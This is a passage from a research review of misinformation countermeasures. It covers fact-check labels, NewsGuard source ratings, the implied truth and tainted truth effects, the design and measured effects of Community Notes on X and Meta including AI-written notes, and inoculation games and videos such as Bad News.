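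Offer-Westort and colleagues did not measure belief, so the labels may have changed it. But this cannot explain why the results for sharing differ, since more than half of Martel and Rand's experiments also measured sharing. Concern for reputation doesn't explain the difference either. If labels work by making people afraid to share a known falsehood in public, they should have reduced sharing on timelines more than in private messages, but they had almost no effect on either.

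The studies also differed in other ways. The Kenyan and Nigerian participants saw at most two labels, while most of the Americans saw several. Many of the American headlines were about party politics, whereas the African posts were about health, and people might share a doubtful remedy in case it helps. American participants may also have been more familiar with fact-checkers. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the American percentages don't reliably predict how labels would work with a different audience and subject.

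### Ratings of whole news sources

Fact-checkers cannot review every post. It takes less work to rate each news source once and show the rating next to everything it publishes. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to review news sites, scores them from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, such as whether a site regularly corrects its errors. Its browser extension marks links to sites that score 60 or more with a green shield and links to lower-scoring sites with a red one.

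In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension on Americans during their ordinary browsing in the summer of 2020. They offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install it and surveyed 3,337 people again after the treatment had begun. They also had web browsing records for 968 participants. The ratings were active for three to four weeks.

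The extension did not reduce belief in six popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, or change belief in four true ones. The differences were less than 0.03 standard deviations, and the study could have detected effects as small as about 0.07. On average, participants did not move to more reliable news sites.

One reason is that more than 65% of participants with browsing records had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, so they had little to change. Participants also spent a median of only a few seconds a day on search results, where they would have seen several ratings side by side. Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the treatment and was 8.6% higher in the two weeks after the ratings stopped working. Aslett and colleagues had not planned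 this analysis in advance and call the result suggestive.

The study therefore doesn't contradict Martel and Rand's results. Their participants had to look at a false headline, usually with a verdict on that headline attached. NewsGuard's users may have heard a false claim from a friend or on television, where no shield appeared. Even when they saw a red shield, it rated the publisher's general practices, not the specific claim. Source ratings also don't flag a misleading story from a usually reliable source, such as the report about the "healthy" doctor who died after a vaccination.

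### A footnote compared with a blur screen

If labels work by informing people, a more prominent label might work better because it is harder to overlook. In March 2023, Gruzd and colleagues tested a footnote against a blur screen by showing 1,500 Canadian Facebook users a simulated feed of 50 posts about the war in Ukraine. Thirty-five posts came from credible news sources, ten were opinions, and five contained pro-Kremlin claims that fact-checkers had rated false. A third of the participants saw the false claims without a warning, a third with a "False Information" footnote, and a third behind a blur screen with the same warning. Everyone spent at least ten minutes in the feed and could like, share or comment as usual.

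The researchers counted shares and reactions to the false posts. They left out comments and laughing reactions, because most comments mocked or disputed the claims. They also left out 302 people who had not interacted with anything.

| | Average interactions with the five false posts |
|---|---|
| No warning | 0.90 |
| Footnote | 0.62 |
| Blur screen | 0.60 |

Both warnings reduced engagement by about a third, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that they work equally well, because the margin of error is wide enough that either could be better by up to about 0.2 interactions, which is large compared with the reduction of 0.3 from each. Still, there was no sign that the blur screen had an advantage large enough to justify hiding the content.

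A warning can reduce engagement without reducing belief, especially the blur screen, which puts an extra click between the reader and the picture. Gruzd and colleagues asked participants afterwards how accurate the five claims were, but used the answers to predict who would engage with the false posts, not to compare the two warnings. They cite an experiment by Sharevski and colleagues in which covers over tweets about COVID-19 vaccines changed how accurate people thought the tweets were, while simple tags did not. The footnote may therefore be as good as the screen at limiting engagement but worse at changing what people believe.

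### The implied truth effect

Labels can also change how readers judge posts that don't have them. A reader who knows that fact-checkers mark false stories may assume that an unmarked story has been checked and found accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and tested it in two experiments with American participants.

They begin with a model of how a perfectly rational reader would interpret a missing label. In a simple version, half of all headlines are true, and the reader thinks that fact-checkers have checked half of the headlines, made no mistakes and labelled only the false ones. Out of 100 headlines, 25 would have a warning. Of the other 75, 50 would be true, so the reader should raise the chance that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 67%. If p is the share of headlines that are true and c is the share that fact-checkers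 have checked, then:

chance that an unlabelled headline is true = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

The effect is small if readers think that few headlines have been checked. If they think 2% have been, the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. The effect disappears if fact-checkers also label the true headlines they have checked, because the unlabelled ones are then the unchecked ones.

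In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw Facebook's "Disputed" warning on six of the false ones. In the second, 1,568 people who sometimes shared political content said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. The warning this time was a red "FALSE" stamp, much more obvious than Facebook's, on three quarters of the false headlines. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75% of all the headlines.

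| | Accuracy rating (0 to 1), first experiment | Would consider sharing, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines, control group without labels | 0.220 | 29.8% |
| False headlines with a warning | 0.187 | 16.1% |
| False headlines without a warning, shown among labelled ones | 0.229 | 36.2% |
| True headlines, control group without labels | 0.530 | 40.9% |
| True headlines without a warning, shown among labelled ones | 0.542 | 44.5% |

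Both experiments found the effect, though in the first it was tiny, about a hundredth of the scale. In the second, people who saw labels on some false headlines were 6.4 percentage points more willing to share the unlabelled false ones than the control group was. When the researchers also put a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, as the model had predicted. Labels also worked better on false headlines that suited the reader's politics, which is the opposite of what would happen if people rejected unwelcome corrections.

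Whether the side effect outweighs the benefit depends on how many false posts get a label. In the second experiment, a label reduced willingness to share by 13.7 points and a missing label increased it by 6.4. If these effects stayed the same, labels would increase the sharing of false headlines overall if fact-checkers labeled fewer than about 32% of them. For belief, the threshold from the first experiment is about 21%. Fact-checkers on a real platform probably label a smaller share than either. These effects would change, though, because readers who know that most posts are unchecked have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Experiments that label half or three quarters of the falsehoods therefore probably exaggerate the side effect on a platform that labels few of them.

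### Who issues the label

A label from a fact-checker might persuade different people than a label from the platform or from an AI system. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested this with 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter in May 2023. Each person saw four true and four false posts and rated how much they trusted each one. Some participants saw the false posts with a warning attributed to fact-checkers, the platform, other users or an AI tool, and the rest saw no warnings.

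All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. On a scale from −1 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust), the AI label lowered it by 0.16, the fact-checkers' label by 0.13, the other users' label by 0.12 and the platform's by 0.11. The differences between sources were not reliable after a correction for the number of comparisons. Effects on willingness to share were smaller still, partly because participants wanted to share very little to begin with. The label from other users had no reliable effect on sharing. (The notes that users write on X are longer than this one-line label, and other users have to approve them first.)

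The label's source mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI label reduced trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' label, and the platform's label had no detectable effect. People who trusted news organisations responded about equally to all four labels. This suggests that some people see an AI system as a more neutral judge than a journalist. But in an earlier experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, which Horne cites, fact-checkers' labels did most to discourage sharing and AI labels did least. Horne's AI label was also only a line of text on posts already known to be false, so it was always correct.

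### Wrong labels and the tainted truth effect

A label on an accurate post can make people doubt something true, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. The idea comes from studies of eyewitness memory, in which a warning that an account contained errors also led people to reject its accurate details. In one experiment with political news, an unfounded warning about an accurate article reduced people's recognition of its facts by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, though only the larger drop was statistically reliable. The warning did not say which facts were supposed to be wrong.

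A specific but wrong verdict appears to do more damage. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, studied this with AI chatbots, which social media companies have added to their platforms while moving away from outside fact-checkers. They asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale before and after questioning a chatbot about each one. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, and searched the web before answering. The researchers gave one chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. Each answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, followed by reasons and sources, making it more like a rebuttal than a one-word label.

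| Change in trust after the chatbot's verdict (five-point scale) | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False headlines | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

The pairs of numbers come from two experiments. In the first, everyone used both chatbots, and in the second, people chose one. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust by about as much as a right one raised it. People were somewhat better at resisting a wrong verdict when the chatbot called a false headline true. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference, even when participants recognised that it was opposed to their own.

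The comparison does not isolate the effect of the chatbots' errors, because the researchers did not choose at random which headlines the chatbots would get wrong. Those headlines may have been harder to judge, which would also make people easier to sway. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot.

The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the true headlines and 85% to 91% of the false ones, and some of their other answers were "unverifiable" rather than wrong. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong warnings when most posts are true. In a feed of 95 true posts and 5 false ones, a system that caught 90% of the false posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones would issue an average of 4.5 correct warnings and 4.75 wrong ones. The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that readers would believe many of the wrong ones.

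## Community Notes on X and Meta

Community Notes relies on volunteers to correct posts, whereas fact-checkers' labels depend on a small number of professionals, whom many readers distrust. Volunteers write short notes, and a note appears under a post only after raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Twitter, now X, began a trial under the name Birdwatch in January 2021 and opened the system to the general public in late 2022. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. People share a post much less once it carries a note, but most proposed notes never appear, and those that do usually appear after most of the sharing is over.

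### How users write and rate notes

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how a note gets published on X. Contributors need a verified phone number, six months of activity on the platform and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their ratings have matched the eventual outcomes often enough. Any user can request a note on a post, and X passes popular requests to its most successful writers. Other contributors then rate the draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees the note only if the ranking algorithm classes it as helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

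Meta's version works much like X's. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count. The author of a post cannot remove a note but can ask for a second review by different contributors. Meta also notifies some people who reposted or commented on the post before the note appeared. A note does not limit who can see the post or how widely it spreads.

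### The rating model

X publishes its ranking algorithm. The algorithm does not simply count votes, because a large group on one side could then push its own notes through. Instead it fits a statistical model to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and leniency is how much more or less generous a rater is than others. A viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle, so the product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms cannot explain. The software places people close together if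 they tend to rate the same notes the same way, without being told who is on the left or the right.

X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and it passes further checks, including a limit on how far the note's viewpoint can be from the middle. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still gave the 0.40 threshold in November 2026.

An invented example shows why a popular note can stay hidden. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and the raters fall into two groups with viewpoints of −1 and +1. Two notes each get 100 ratings.

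| | Note liked by one side | Note liked by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the −1 group | 90, averaging 0.9 | 50, averaging 0.8 |
| Ratings from the +1 group | 10, averaging 0.1 | 50, averaging 0.8 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

The first note has the higher average rating and would narrowly win a vote. But the model attributes much of its support to viewpoint. It predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 from the group on the note's side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 from the other group, which leaves a helpfulness score of only 0.2. The second note's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so all its approval above the mean counts as helpfulness.

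The real software also penalises large scores, so that a handful of ratings doesn't have too much influence. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. When a few early ratings could mean either that a note is helpful or that it suits one side, the model therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint, and the note needs more ratings to count as helpful.

### Agreement and accuracy

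The algorithm measures agreement and does not check whether a note is true. The notes that pass still seem to be reliable, at least on subjects with good reference sources. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The larger problem is that accurate notes can fail to pass when one side dislikes them.

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyses 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings each, using X's public data from June 2026. X had shown 10.85% of them. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Notes were therefore less likely to appear on the subjects most prone to political manipulation.

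A single line is also too simple to describe raters' viewpoints. The model predicted ratings better when Andreou and Sirivianos added a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Two raters can vote the same way and still disagree about whether to believe official statistics. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the hidden notes may have been worse, and requiring agreement on both lines would hide still more. But the result shows that a note can have support from both political sides and still be hidden because people disagree about whom to trust.

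The way X treats raters could make them seem to agree more than they do. Contributors gain standing when their ratings match a note's final status, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that marking one helpful can count against a rater if the algorithm later classes the note as unhelpful. A rater who cares about standing has a reason to predict the outcome instead of giving an honest opinion. Organised groups are another risk. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a small share of biased or careless raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

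### How many misleading posts get a note

The 10.85% figure is a share of notes, so it doesn't measure how many misleading posts go uncorrected. Several people may write notes on the same post, some notes are poor, and some argue that a post needs no correction. But the figure for posts is similarly low. De and colleagues found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one shown.

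Counts that start from known falsehoods are more informative, because they include posts for which nobody proposed a note. NewsGuard, which produces the source ratings in the previous section, looked for notes on false claims about the 2026 American midterm elections. X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard sells a competing service and chose the claims, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentage, but it is consistent with the low publication rate for election notes.

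Coverage on Meta's platforms is probably no better. The company has said that more than 1.4 million contributors have produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million Americans saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that these totals are little evidence of effectiveness, since they do not include how many misleading posts went without a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked false posts on Instagram that one fact-checking website had debunked, and found notes on only 3% of them. This tests whether volunteers cover the same posts as professionals, and volunteers may have corrected others that the website missed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, also reviewed notes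 from the midterms, the first nationwide American vote since Meta dropped fact-checkers, and found that many were not fact-checks.

Volunteers also rely on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. About one note in twenty on X explicitly cites a fact-checking organisation, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. If platforms stop paying these organisations and some close, volunteers will have fewer sources to link to.

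### Reposts, likes and views after a note appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied 40,078 posts on X on which users had proposed notes. To estimate how a noted post would have done without its note, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of posts without a visible note whose engagement had grown at the same pace until the note appeared. They attributed the later difference in engagement to the note.

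After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the synthetic control, likes 44.1% lower, replies 21.9% lower and views 13.5% lower. Views probably fell least because a note makes people less willing to repost, but the post still appears in the feeds of the author's followers. Over a post's whole life the reductions were much smaller, a little over a tenth for reposts and about a twentieth for views, because so much of the activity came before the note.

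Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect after a note was published. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, they matched posts with visible notes to similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and compared how reposting changed in each group. They first put the reduction at 62.0%, but the published version gives 61.2%, according to the University of Giessen. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. The two teams used different comparison posts and different periods, which could explain the gap between 46% and 61%.

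Neither team could assign notes at random. Posts with visible notes are those that people on both sides agree are misleading, and their spread might slow sooner even without a note. Both teams guarded against this by checking that noted posts and their comparison posts had followed similar trends before the notes appeared. In an experiment that Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter reported in 2022, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. The effect on a post's total reposts is probably larger, since each person who decides against sharing also prevents later shares by their followers.

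### Delay

Posts on X spread faster than volunteers can agree on notes for them. Chuai and colleagues found that posts that eventually received a visible note collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. The median delay before a note appeared was 18.1 hours, and the mean was 61.4 hours because some notes took days. Their later work found that only 13.5% of helpful notes were in place by the time the post had reached the halfway point of its spread.

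A rough calculation shows how much delay limits a note's effect. Renault and colleagues estimated that a post has reached about 80% of its audience by the time a note appears. If the note then halves the remaining spread, it prevents about 10% of the total, which is close to what Slaughter and colleagues found. If the same note appeared when only 20% of the audience had seen the post, it would prevent about 40%.

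Late notes also seem less effective at reducing the reposts still to come. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, notes that appeared four to eight hours after a post reduced later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites a similar pattern, in which notes within 12 hours reduced reposts by about half and notes after 47 hours hardly reduced them.

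Part of the delay comes from the design. Someone has to notice the post, research it and write a note, and then enough people from both sides have to rate it. X could show notes after fewer ratings, but a small organised group could then get a note shown more easily. Individual users can reply to a post without waiting for anyone. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.3% of misleading posts received a reply disputing them within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. But replies are easy to miss, and nobody has checked whether they are right.

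A late note can still limit reposting, but it cannot correct what earlier readers believe unless they return to the post and see it. Meta's notifications may reach some of these readers, but only those who interacted with the post.

### What authors do after a note

Users more often delete posts that get a visible note. Chuai and colleagues found that users had deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden. The published version of the study estimates that a visible note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3%. A separate study, described in the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found a smaller difference, with users 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. Notes therefore cause some removal, although the decision is left to users, who often make it late.

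Users who delete a post may not become more careful afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after each correction. They compared users who had received a visible note with users who had written similar posts but whose notes stayed hidden. A GPT model rated how misleading the users' other posts were.

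The first visible note made almost no difference to how much people posted (an estimated change of −0.1%, with a margin of error from −2.7% to 2.6%). The number of misleading posts they wrote didn't reliably change either. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts had been the most misleading posted 10.2% more after a correction. They also appeared to write 8.3% more misleading posts, though the evidence for this was weaker. These accounts matter most because misinformation tends to come from a small minority of users. About a third of the corrected accounts had notes on more than one post, and these accounts received 76.2% of all the corrections.

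The extra posting might be a reaction to public criticism, or an attempt to regain attention. Some users may benefit from a note. Wirtschafter and Majumder found that users who received one, particularly those with few followers, often gained followers afterwards. In earlier, more encouraging research, Borwankar and colleagues found that users posted less and wrote more thoughtfully after receiving a note. The 2026 study is much larger and covers the system in its current public form, so its result should probably carry more weight. Whichever result holds, a drop in reposts of one post can't be used to predict what the same account will post next.

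### Readers' beliefs and trust

There is much less evidence on what readers believe than on reposts. X's public data record what people do with a post, but not whether they believe it.

Drolsbach and colleagues compared community notes with simple warnings that a post was misleading. People trusted the notes more, mainly because the notes gave reasons. They did not seem to trust other users more than professional fact-checkers in general. The notes also helped people identify misleading posts. In an experiment by Kankham and Hou, notes were good at reducing belief in false rumours that people hoped were true, but showing related news articles worked better for frightening rumours.

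An analysis of replies to posts on X found that anger rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger increases on political posts. This shows that people had read the note and reacted to it, but not whether they believed it or whether they were angry with the post's author or the people who wrote the note.

A note is a short rebuttal, so it probably lowers belief in a post's claim for a while, as corrections did in survey experiments. However, X's users may scroll past it. The main studies of notes on X have no comparison group of people who never saw the post, so they cannot be used to compare notes with removal.

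### AI systems that write notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. A system's drafts must pass quality checks before it can submit notes for human contributors to rate. It can submit more notes per day if raters like the ones it has written. AI systems do not vote on which notes X shows.

The first detailed evaluation is *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. It covers seven months of public data up to March 2026, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total.

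| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share shown, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |

Raters called AI notes biased or argumentative less often than human notes. On political subjects, X showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. Some of this lead comes from how posts are selected, because X gives AI writers a list of posts that users have already flagged as needing a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested a single AI writer, and X showed 13.07% of its notes compared with 18.02% of the human notes in the sample. They attribute the gap to their system submitting notes later and so collecting fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

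The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. This accounted for 50.6% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, but the post was only making a joke. Another correctly placed a politician at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Human raters caught these accurate but unnecessary notes before the public saw them, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

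AI note writing has grown quickly since then. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe an AI writer they run for X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before it admitted AI writers. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI notes, which suggests many would otherwise have had none.

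The system predicts which posts are likely to get a published note and drafts notes with versions of Grok, X's AI model. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submission, the system deletes a note if its early ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save volunteers' time, and the figures support them. But the system also learns to write what raters will approve, and their approval is a good substitute for accuracy only as long as they check the sources.

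R Street warned that a few AI operators could come to control a large share of the notes people see. Three months later, the platform's own system was writing more than half of them. Human raters can block a bad note, but they are less able to notice a misleading post for which the AI writer has proposed no note. Other contributors can still write notes on such posts, and 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

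Writing more notes does little to reduce delays if too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a final verdict had fewer than the ten ratings they needed. The median time from writing a note to a verdict is about six hours, roughly as long as a post takes to collect half its early reposts. Even if an AI system wrote every note immediately, much of the spread would therefore happen before the notes received a verdict, unless people also rated them faster.

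### The Oversight Board's opinion and what Meta still removes

Before expanding notes beyond the United States, Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its content decisions independently, which countries to leave out. The Board answered in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

The Board thought that notes could improve debate and support free expression, but it had "serious doubts" about how far they can deal with misinformation linked to harm, because notes are delayed, few are published, and they rely on good outside sources. It said notes may be inadequate as the primary safeguard in crises and armed conflicts, because people can act on a false rumour within hours.

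The Board was also concerned that notes could do harm. In a country with organised disinformation networks, coordinated accounts could vote misleading notes into view. Where the government punishes critics, contributors could be in danger. Where people are divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics, the majority groups on either side of one divide might agree on a note that is unfair to a minority. This weakness comes from placing viewpoints on a single line, and Andreou and Sirivianos measured it on X. The Board advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries in crisis or conflict and those with a record of large disinformation networks. It also advised leaving out repressive countries until Meta could show that it protects contributors' privacy.

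The Board assessed risks and did not test Meta's system. Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence, and the Board did not assess how well notes had worked in the United States or whether fact-checkers did better. Most of its evidence came from research on X and from outside experts, including fact-checkers with an interest in the outcome.

Meta agreed to follow part of the recommendation. In September 2026 it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, where people can sign up as contributors but Meta does not yet publish notes. It says it will end fact-checking in those countries only once it is confident that notes work well there.

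*Community Notes PAO*, Meta's reply to the Board, says that notes do not replace content moderation. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes such as elections. These are the cases in which waiting 18 hours for volunteers to agree could do the most damage. Meta leaves most other false claims to notes in the United States and to fact-checkers elsewhere.

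## Inoculation through games, videos and advertisements

Inoculation is meant to reach readers earlier than community notes and fact-checks, which arrive only after a post has begun to spread. Short videos help people recognise the manipulation techniques they explain. Psychologists still disagree about whether the best-known game improves players' judgement or only makes them distrust all news. Field trials have not shown that inoculation changes what people share.

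### Lessons about a claim and lessons about a technique

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which use a weakened virus to prepare the body for a stronger one. Inoculation warns people about manipulation and shows them a weakened example with a refutation. The warning should put them on their guard, and the refuted example should give them an answer to use against real manipulation.

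Traditionally, each inoculation treatment dealt with a single issue. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested one such treatment against a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants estimated the percentage of experts who agree that humans cause it. The average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among people who saw only the petition, but rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among those who read the inoculation text before the petition.

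An inoculation text about one subject is little help against false claims about another, such as vaccines. Researchers have therefore turned to teaching people to recognise techniques that recur across subjects, such as the false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones. A headline saying that we must either improve schools or deal with crime is an example, since a government could do both. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) calls the two approaches issue-based and technique-based inoculation. The technique-based approach seems to be weaker, since Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which lessons about specific content had larger effects than lessons about techniques.

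### The *Bad News* game

*Bad News* is a free browser game, about 15 minutes long, in which the player runs a fake news operation. The player chooses what to post and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. Meters track both, and the game ends early if credibility falls to zero. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating someone, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game's humorous fake stories serve as the weakened dose.

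The game's designers published the first test of it in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019). About 14,000 players volunteered to rate the reliability of the same five headlines before and after playing. Ratings of the three false headlines fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations and ratings of the two true ones by no more than 0.04. The study had no comparison group, but the result suggested that players had learned to spot falsehoods without losing trust in accurate news.

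### Ninety-second videos and the YouTube campaign

Few people will play a game for 15 minutes, so the researchers also made videos that could run as advertisements. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on five animations of about a minute and a half. The one on incoherence warns viewers that people may try to mislead them, explains why arguments that contradict each other should not persuade anyone, and shows an example in a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. All the examples are fictional and non-political, so that viewers don't feel the lesson is aimed at their side.

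In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, half the participants watched one of these videos and the other half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions, one that used the technique and a neutral one of similar content and length, and each participant saw one of the two at random. Because the manipulative posts did not have to be false, these experiments are among the few tests of manipulation in the wider sense.

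The table gives the improvement in people's ability to separate manipulative posts from neutral ones in the first five experiments, in standard deviations.

| Subject of the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
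| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The effect shrinks from left to right in nearly every row. People who had just heard what a false dilemma is were much better at naming one, but only somewhat less inclined to trust or share it.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran the videos on emotional language and false dilemmas as advertisements before other YouTube videos. About 967,000 Americans watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a single headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisements. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often, a median of 18 hours after watching. The standardised difference between the two proportions was h = 0.09, where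 0.2 conventionally counts as small. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The false-dilemma video had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

At about five cents a view, even a small effect could be worth paying for. But every headline in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique, so the test could not show whether people who had recently watched a video about emotional language would choose that answer for any headline, even a neutral one.

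### Do players judge better or doubt more?

Much of the research on inoculation also leaves open how it affects accurate content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and willingness to share it by 0.23. Both figures cover only misleading content.

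*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, the second of which takes five minutes and is about COVID-19. It separated sensitivity from response bias with measures that make fewer assumptions than d-prime and c. The sensitivity measure is, in effect, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The bias measure runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

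| Group | Sensitivity before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first survey (13,564 players) | 0.88, 0.91* | −0.09, 0.04* |
| *Bad News*, experiment with a control group (96) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24* |
| *Tetris*, control group in the same experiment (102) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* (151) | 0.86, 0.89* | 0.05, 0.21* |
| Control group for *Go Viral!* (235) | 0.84, 0.86* | 0.08, 0.11 |

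Both games made players more doubtful. Sensitivity rose significantly in the first survey, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The two true ones said that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players already rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt news they had seen for months. If a game only taught people to take a point off any headline they were unsure about, obscure false headlines might fall from 3 to 2 while famous true ones stayed at 6. The gap would widen even though nobody had learned to tell true headlines from false ones.

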